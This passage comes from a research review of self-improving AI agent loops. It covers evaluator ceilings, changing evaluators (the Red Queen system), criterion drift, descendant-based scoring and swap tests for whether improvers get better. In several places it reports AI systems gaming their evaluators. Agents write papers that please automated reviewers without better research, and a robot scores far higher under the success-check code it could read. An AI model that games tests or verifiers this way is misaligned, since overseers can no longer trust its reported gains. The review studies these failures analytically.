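A loop can also improve abilities that its evaluator doesn't measure. In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions, which score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The search judged the agents only on how well the robot walked. In five of the ten runs, the researchers made walking harder in stages by adding obstacles. They then had the best agent from each run write reward functions for jumping. All five agents from the runs with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five from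 the runs without. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but practice on harder walking tasks could plausibly help with jumping. Once the walking score stops rising, though, the loop can't distinguish changes that help jumping from changes that harm it.

The second step depends on the kind of evaluator. A test with 500 tasks has a maximum score, but in self-play Go the opponent improves along with the program, so the results stay informative. A proof checker works as well on a hard theorem as on an easy one, although someone has to keep supplying harder theorems.

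A more general limit applies even to evaluators without a maximum score. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that an evaluator that always finishes and never accepts a false improvement must miss some real ones, a result similar to the one from Rice's theorem. As before, the missed improvements may not matter in practice.

The third step leaves out feedback from the world. *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) quotes an essay by the reinforcement learning specialists David Silver and Richard Sutton. They argue that rewards based on human judgment usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that people underrate. They recommend rewards that come from the environment instead. For example, a system that runs a greenhouse could learn from the weight of the harvest and find a watering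 schedule that no gardener would have approved in advance.

This removes the limit on what a human judge can recognise, but someone still has to decide that weight is the right measure, rather than taste or the amount of water used. So the ceiling argument supports a narrower conclusion than its fourth step. A loop can't reliably select improvements that don't change the evidence it receives, but better evidence can raise the limit.

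### Which feedback has produced gains

If the evidence sets the limit, loops with more reliable feedback should improve more. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ordered the types of feedback from strongest to weakest:

1. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, never accept a result that breaks their rules.
2. Execution feedback comes from running something, such as a program's tests. It is reliable but incomplete, since a faulty program can pass.
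3. Learned judges, including reward models and judge models, are limited by their own competence, and a system can learn to exploit them.
4. Internal signals, such as a model's confidence in its answer, cost the least and are the easiest to game.

They find that demonstrated improvements follow this order. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on the top two types. The order is plausible, and most of the evidence in earlier sections fits it. But formal verifiers work for only a few kinds of task, while a model can report its confidence about anything, so a loop for improving essays can't simply switch to stronger feedback.

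The survey is weak evidence for the order. It describes the order as "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law", and it doesn't compare the sizes of the gains. One person checked and corrected the automatic classification of the papers, 74% of which appeared in 2026. The survey can include work inside the leading companies only if they publish it.

Circularity is also a problem, because demonstrating a gain requires a reliable check. A system that learned to write much better essays might have improved as much as one that learned to prove theorems, but its developers would have had more trouble showing it. Formal verifiers are also most common in mathematics and programming, so the subjects themselves may explain some of the difference.

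A better test would keep the task and the model the same and vary only the feedback. Simonds and colleagues came close to this in their Countdown experiment, where a judge model with the right prompt did about as well as an exact checker. A good judge can therefore match feedback ranked above it, at least on a simple puzzle.

Chen, Wang and Qu also describe the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and a single outside check at the third round made the answers start changing again. The study is more direct evidence that outside feedback matters, but it measured how much the answers changed, and a model with nothing left to correct would also make fewer changes.

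### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues tried to raise the ceiling by improving the evaluator along with the agents it scores. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis, Leigh Van Valen's idea that species must constantly evolve to keep up with one another. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system edits only the code and instructions around a language model. Each version in its archive contains agents for a task, such as writing papers, an evaluator, such as a reviewer, and an agent that edits all of this code, including its own.

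The search works as follows:

1. During each period, one evaluator scores all the agents and does not change.
2. The search also produces new evaluators and tests them on an anchor set, a fixed collection of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, this was 100 real papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted.
3. At a checkpoint, the evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor set takes over. The current evaluator stays if there is a tie.
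4. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It scores earlier agents again only when the search returns to them.
5. The checkpoints come further and further apart, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 evaluations, and so on.

The cautious estimate is a lower confidence bound. The system starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, updates this with the results, and takes the value that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding. The estimate is about 53% for an evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right, and about 70% for one that gets 78 of 100 right. The second would win despite its slightly lower score, because it was tested on ten times as many examples.

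Erasing old scores prevents the search from mixing scores from two evaluators. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after the switch to a new evaluator (Spearman correlation of at least 0.90).

The widening gaps between checkpoints limit how many scores the system must redo. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the doubling schedule requires at most 16,383 repeat scores. If the evaluator could change after every evaluation, the maximum would be about 75 million.

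### Clear gains on papers, mixed results elsewhere

The largest improvement was in writing papers, measured against a similar search in which the evaluator never changed. Each finished writer produced 100 papers, and four language-model reviewers judged them.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, five times the search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Sakana's automated research system | 1% | 2% | 5% |
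| From HyperAgents, an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| From the baseline search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| From the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average acceptance | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The average acceptance rates of the Red Queen writers were 1.78 and 1.86 times the baseline's. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as these writers and could have favoured them. Without that reviewer, the ratios are still 1.64 and 1.70.

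But no person read the papers. Chen, Wang and Qu describe another study, ResearchArena, in which automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviews by people, and reviews that also examined the underlying work, showed that these ratings were too high. The Red Queen writers may likewise have learned to write papers that look better without doing better research.

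The margins were narrower on mathematical proofs. On 20 Olympiad problems, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the baseline and 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so these differences could be due to chance. At an earlier stage of the search, the Red Queen agent only matched the baseline. The hand-designed system also earned full marks on more proofs, 55.0% against 48.3%. Without the grader from the Red Queen search, the best agent's average fell to 4.03, slightly below the hand-designed system's 4.08.

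On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, the Red Queen agent solved 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks and the baseline solved 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks. It is also unclear whether better evaluation caused the difference. The search had replaced its code reviewer three times before it found the winning agent, but every reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the programs that failed their tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no information.

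### Correcting a reviewer that favoured AI-written papers

The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of a test set of human-written papers, but 64% of papers by the baseline writer and 86% of papers by the best Red Queen writer. These AI-written papers were accepted at 1.42 and 1.91 times the rate of the human-written papers.

To counter this kind of bias, the Red Queen system collected AI-written papers that its previous reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. These papers counted for a quarter of a reviewer's score, and the anchor set for the rest. The search selected a reviewer with stricter instructions, without retraining the language model itself. This reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers. It was 80% accurate on the human papers, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

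Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The method also treats every AI-written paper in the collection as one that deserved rejection. The researchers set this standard, since the anchor set contained only human papers.

### When the standard changes

Changing the evaluator creates a new source of error, criterion drift, in which a score changes because the standard has changed. If a loop scores the candidate with a new evaluator and compares the result with the incumbent's old score,

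change in score = candidate's lead under the new evaluator + change in the incumbent's score when the evaluator changes.

Suppose the old reviewer accepted 60% of the incumbent's essays and the new reviewer accepts 70% of the candidate's. If the new reviewer would accept 75% of the incumbent's essays, the candidate is 5 points worse. It appears 10 points better because the new reviewer's more lenient standard adds 15 points.

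A stricter standard can hide progress in the same way. In comparison runs, a writer whose reviewer could change ended with about 90% acceptance from its own reviewer, while the writer with a fixed reviewer reached 100%. Iacob and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't comparable.

The effect can be large even when both standards describe the same task. In *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026), robots built libraries of lessons from their task attempts. One robot could read the code that decided whether an attempt had succeeded. Using its library, it solved 65.0% of test episodes under that code's criteria but only 13.5% under a different version of the criteria. A loop that switched from the second version to the first would record a gain of more than 50 points with no change in the robot.

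Scoring the incumbent again under the new evaluator corrects a single comparison, but a series of promotions can still go in a circle. If reviewers alternate between preferring detailed essays and preferring short ones, a writer could keep switching styles to match. Each switch would be a real gain by the current reviewer's standard, yet every second switch would return the writer to the original style.

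To measure progress over the whole run, developers need at least one standard that stays the same. Iacob and colleagues measured the reviewers against the anchor set and the finished writers with the panel of four reviewers. The system in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps changing its list of an agent's weaknesses, but uses the list only to decide what to try next. It promotes a change only if the score on a separate, fixed set of tasks rises by more than a preset margin. With one language model, the average score on unseen tasks rose from 44.2% to 53.7%, while the best competing method reached 49.2%.

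### Who chooses the standard

An anchor set stops evaluators from drifting but also creates a new ceiling. If the system measures accuracy on the whole set, each replacement evaluator must get at least one more example right than the one before it, so 100 equally weighted examples allow at most 100 replacements. A reviewer that judged papers better than the people who labelled them would also lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

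In a post about their system, Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest using the anchor set only as a guardrail and adding other goals, as they did with the AI-written papers, but someone has to choose those goals too.

They expect models to do more of this work, and argue that AI systems can exceed what fixed tests allow only if evaluation improves automatically. Some evidence suggests that models can write usable tests. In *VeriEvolve* (2026), agents turned written instructions for computer tasks into executable checks, which they had to leave unchanged while they improved their methods. The checks agreed with an independent verifier on 113 of 122 results that had not been used to build them.

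*Veritas* (2026) also reports that the program around a model affects the quality of its checks. On one benchmark, checks from the paper's own program scored 0.79 for agreement with the official verdicts, where 1 is perfect, and the best alternative scored 0.73. When the paper's checks were wrong, they usually rejected a correct solution. Such mistakes don't promote bad candidates, but they can lower the ceiling because the loop discards real improvements.

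A system may detect that its evaluator has stopped working. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. Midway through, its candidates were setting records on the system's own development score, but their results on an outside test weren't improving. The system then began counting a high development score against a candidate. It could make this correction only because people had supplied the outside test.

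In all of these cases, people had already decided what the system should achieve. There is more doubt that models can make that decision. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish judging a proposed research direction from choosing which questions to consider. Even for judging directions, they cite a test of twelve leading models on 1,099 research proposals, which found the models too optimistic to be the only initial filter. On choosing questions, they point out that a loop with an honest and accurate evaluator can keep improving its answers to a question that is no longer worth asking.

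*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* objects that a model's authority matters more than its accuracy, because a long search will exploit the mistakes of any judge that has the final say. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that AI systems could produce ever better successors by themselves. He told Live Science, in *Could AI ever build itself?*, that they would also have to improve their own hardware and test themselves exhaustively in the real world.

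Despite these doubts, models may still be able to choose a good standard, but there is no accepted way yet to measure whether they can. Chen, Wang and Qu suggest giving systems deliberately outdated or wrong goals and scoring them on whether they notice. They say that no such benchmark exists, but that researchers could build one today.

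## Telling whether the improvement process itself has got better

A fixed standard can show that a system has improved since an earlier round, but not whether the part that produces the improvements has got better too. A change may help with today's tasks but do nothing for later rounds, or the reverse.

Suppose a coding agent solves 50% of its test tasks, and each round of self-modification adds one percentage point. One proposed change makes the agent keep notes on every modification it has tried and read them before attempting another. The notes take up space the agent needs for its tasks, so its score drops to 48%, and a loop that promotes only higher scores would reject the change. But with the notes, the agent stops repeating failed ideas, and each later round adds three points instead of one. The two versions are level after one round, and after five the agent with notes solves 63%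 of the tasks while the one without solves 55%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats an agent's programming score as a sign of how well it can improve itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because rewriting an agent's code is itself a programming task. That is plausible for programming but doesn't extend to other skills. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent could learn to write better poetry without getting better at modifying its own code.

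### Scoring an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption for programming. An agent's descendants are the agents it produces by modifying itself, the agents those produce, and so on. After each search, the researchers measured the Pearson correlation between the score that had guided it and the best score that any of an agent's descendants reached. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. For an agent's own score, the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.44.

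Their alternative pools the results of a whole line of descent:

pooled score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests taken by the agent and its descendants.

If agent A passes 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 40, its pooled score is 28%. If agent B passes only 4 of 10 but its descendants pass 27 of 40, its pooled score is 62%. A search guided by pooled scores would favour B, even though A has the higher score of its own. The system's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

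The search uses the pooled score as follows:

1. At each step, the program either creates a new agent or gives an existing one a single test. It creates one whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.
2. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from the range of success rates that fit the agent's pooled results, and picks the agent with the highest number. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes wins and gets a chance to prove itself.
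3. To choose which agent to test, it does the same with each agent's own results. Good agents therefore get more tests and count for more in their ancestors' pooled scores.
4. As the budget runs out, the program narrows the ranges, so chance matters less.

The pooled score predicted the best descendant better. To avoid predicting a result from itself, the researchers left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant. The table compares the pooled score with the scores used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and by SICA, another self-improving coding agent. The weighted figures give more influence to agents whose scores are based on more tests.

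| Score used as the predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: own score | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: pooled score | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

On SWE-bench, most of the pooled score's advantage depends on the weighting. Each method also produced its own family of agents, so the rows describe different agents.

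Chance error probably explains part of the weakness of agents' own scores. If an agent solves half of 10 tasks, its score has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and that much noise weakens the score's correlation with any other measure. Pooling adds many more results, so it would help even if programming skill and the ability to improve were the same thing.

The evidence that better prediction leads to a better search is thin. After 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as many processor-hours, but Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to running tests and modifications in parallel. There is stronger evidence that the search improved on its starting agent. An agent from a longer search solved 40.1% of a related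 set of tasks that the search had never used, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent.

The pooled score also measures something slightly different from the ability to improve, because descendants inherit their ancestor's code. An agent that starts at 55% and whose best descendant reaches 57% ranks above one that starts at 40% and whose best descendant reaches 56%. That ranking is right for someone who wants the best final agent, even though the second agent's line gained 16 points and the first's only 2. But the gains don't show which agent was better at improving either, because a weak agent may have more mistakes that are easy to fix.

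### Why a single run cannot settle it

In a self-improving loop, the system and its improver change together. By the time the later improver gets to work, the system it works on is no longer the one the earlier improver had. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver, good or bad, gains 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. (B might already solve most tasks but write its answers in a format that the scoring program rejects, so that one small repair is enough.)

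| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1, observed | 0.8, never observed |
| Later improver | 0.1, never observed | 0.8, observed |

If the loop happens to reach A early and B late, its records contain only the two observed results. The later improver appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good from either starting point. Comparing only systems with equal scores doesn't help, since A and B have the same score.

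Shrinking gains also don't prove that the improver has got worse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe ECG-RSI, whose gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in one round to 3.01 and then 0.38. The improver may have got worse, or it may have got better while the remaining improvements became harder to find.

Repeating the whole run doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the state of the system completely determines which improver works on it, no number of runs can rule out that changing the improver makes no difference. If random changes sometimes pair different improvers with the same system, the records do contain some information about which is better. But a loop comes close to meeting the proof's condition if it alters its improver only through the changes it keeps.

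### The swap test

A swap test fills in the missing cells of the table. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one starting system and the same budget, then audit the successors each produces. The later improver is better from that starting point if its successors are better on average. The audit needs fresh tasks because luck can raise a loop's score when nothing improves, and an unrelated grader because a related one can confirm a false gain.

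The copies must match in everything except the improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reject one published comparison because the later improver came with research notes that contained parts of solutions to the new tasks. They also recommend stating whether the result applies to one starting system or to the average over several, since an improver that is good at repairing weak systems may not help a strong one much.

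Comparisons of improvers have had mixed results. MetaRSI applied its original improver and an updated version to separate copies of the same released system. The updated version added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. STOP, a program that improves other programs and can also rewrite itself, produced a better improver when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In a test of AIDE², an improver found by automatic search and one designed by people started from the same point and finished at 0.780 and 0.782, a result the paper calls inconclusive.

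A swap test shows that an improver got better once. To show that the gains compound, with each improver producing a better one, researchers have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage grows. No one has done this in robotics yet. Luo and colleagues found studies in which robots got better at tasks and at learning, but none that isolated a gain due to recursion. They propose a two-round experiment to test whether what an improver learns in one round makes its next revision better.

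### Freezing the improver in Hyperagents

A more common test is to run the loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver throughout. The systems in *Hyperagents* suit this comparison because each is a single program with two parts. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent (the improver) can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times for 100 rounds. The median accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper was 71.0% with a changing meta agent and 0% with a frozen one. The scores for writing reward functions for a simulated robot were 0.372 and 0.213, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

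The paper-review result is less impressive than it looks. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, while random guesses in the right format would have been 50% accurate. The researchers acknowledge that much of the gain could therefore come from learning to format answers correctly.

Even without that complication, the comparison would measure something different from a swap test, because the two runs are working on different task agents after the first few rounds. The result shows that letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run, which may be all a developer needs to know. It doesn't show that the final meta agent would beat the original one from the same starting point.

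Another experiment by the same group comes much closer to a swap test. It tested meta agents developed on paper review and robotics on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not accept this transfer experiment as a swap test because it transferred the task agent along with the meta agent. A version of the paper dated 3 November 2026 also reports results from transferring only one of them. The meta agents stayed fixed for 50 rounds, and the table gives the median gain in grading accuracy.

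| | Original meta agent | Later meta agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original task agent | 0.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Later task agent | 10.0 points | 63.0 points |

Starting from the same original task agent, the later meta agent gained 62 points and the original meta agent gained nothing. Replacing only the task agent made little difference on average, with a gain of 10 points, though the results varied so much that the confidence interval runs from 0 to 56. This is good evidence that the meta agent had become better at making improvements, and that what it had learned was not specific to paper review or robotics. Among other things, the later programs recorded the results of earlier versions and kept written notes on what to try next, much like the agent in the opening example.

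The starting point still limits the conclusion. The original grader also scored zero because of its answer format, so the test partly measures how well each meta agent can notice and repair a broken format. Starting from a grader that already worked would be more informative. The researchers did run the loop from an existing grader, ProofAutoGrader, and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. But they report no matching run with the original meta agent, so the reported results don't show how much of the four-point gain came from the improved meta agent.

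The advantage also nearly disappeared in longer runs in which the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the systems that started with transferred agents reached 64.0% and those that started from scratch reached 61.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The original meta agents may have caught up, or both groups may have been close to the highest accuracy the underlying language model allows. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

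### How often researchers make the comparison

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also counted how many studies test what they claim. They searched an online archive for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement or a close variant. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of those called their own system recursive self-improvement. The table covers these 90.

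| What the study reports | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks that played no part in selecting anything | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| An audit of two or more complete runs of the loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A swap test with matched budgets, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

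Almost three-quarters of the studies describe only one run or don't give the number of runs. This is understandable because complete runs are expensive, but it means we can't tell whether the loop usually works or only worked once.

The shortage of swap tests has less to do with limited computing power. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a related comparison, and in 22 of those the new process did better. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one. Another three started both improvers from the same system but did not report equal budgets, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator instead of the improver. Many of these teams could have run a swap test with the computing power they used on a different experiment.

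The census's weaknesses mostly make the field look better than it is. The language model that proposed the classifications was much less reliable than the person who checked a random sample. In that sample, 22 studies described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Only 45% of those studies tested on tasks that hadn't been used for selection, compared with 60% in the census, and 14% audited repeated runs, compared with 22% in the census.

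The count of swap tests is more reliable because a person reclassified every comparison without seeing the earlier answers. The person's classifications matched the earlier ones on the type of comparison 81% of the time. The researchers adopted the person's version, then removed two comparisons whose starting systems weren't identical. But with so few studies, the 95% confidence interval for the 15% runs from 6% to 34%.

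Searching for a phrase also misses similar work that goes by another name. To check this, Chen, Zhu and Zheng classified 20 well-known studies that another survey had picked as representative. Their own search had missed 18 of them. Five of the 20 had audited repeated runs. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had run a swap test with matched budgets. The 20 studies aren't a random sample, but they show the same gap.

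The other improvers may still be better than the ones they replaced. The census counts only what papers report, and researchers may have run experiments that their papers leave out.

### The pace of a whole laboratory

At a company, the improver includes the researchers, their tools and their chips as well as the models. METR concluded that development at Anthropic runs about twice as fast as a year earlier but, like the record of a single run, this doesn't show what caused the change. The cause may be better models, more chips, more staff or a period in which improvements were easier to find.

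Suppose a laboratory's pace of improvement doubles, and its extra chips and staff would have raised it by 50% without any help from models. The models then account for a factor of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33. The laboratory can observe the doubling but has to estimate the 50%. If the faster pace lasts for years, a lucky run of easy improvements becomes a less likely explanation, but the laboratory still needs that estimate to work out how much of the change is due to AI.

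A company can't repeat a year of research with last year's model, but it can run a swap test on a smaller scale. It could give an older and a newer model identical copies of the company's training code, the same chips and the same number of hours, then audit the models they produce. The test of LM2LM, which trains a proposer, took roughly this form, with the proposer facing the same research situations before and after training. On average, its proposals were harmful before training and helpful afterwards.

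The trained model was clearly the better proposer, but it had not improved itself, since researchers designed its training and its rewards came from another model's forecasts. This kind of test also doesn't measure how much a model helps researchers. A model that is little use alone may still save them a great deal of time. To measure this, a company would have to randomly assign researchers to the older or newer model and give both groups the same starting code.
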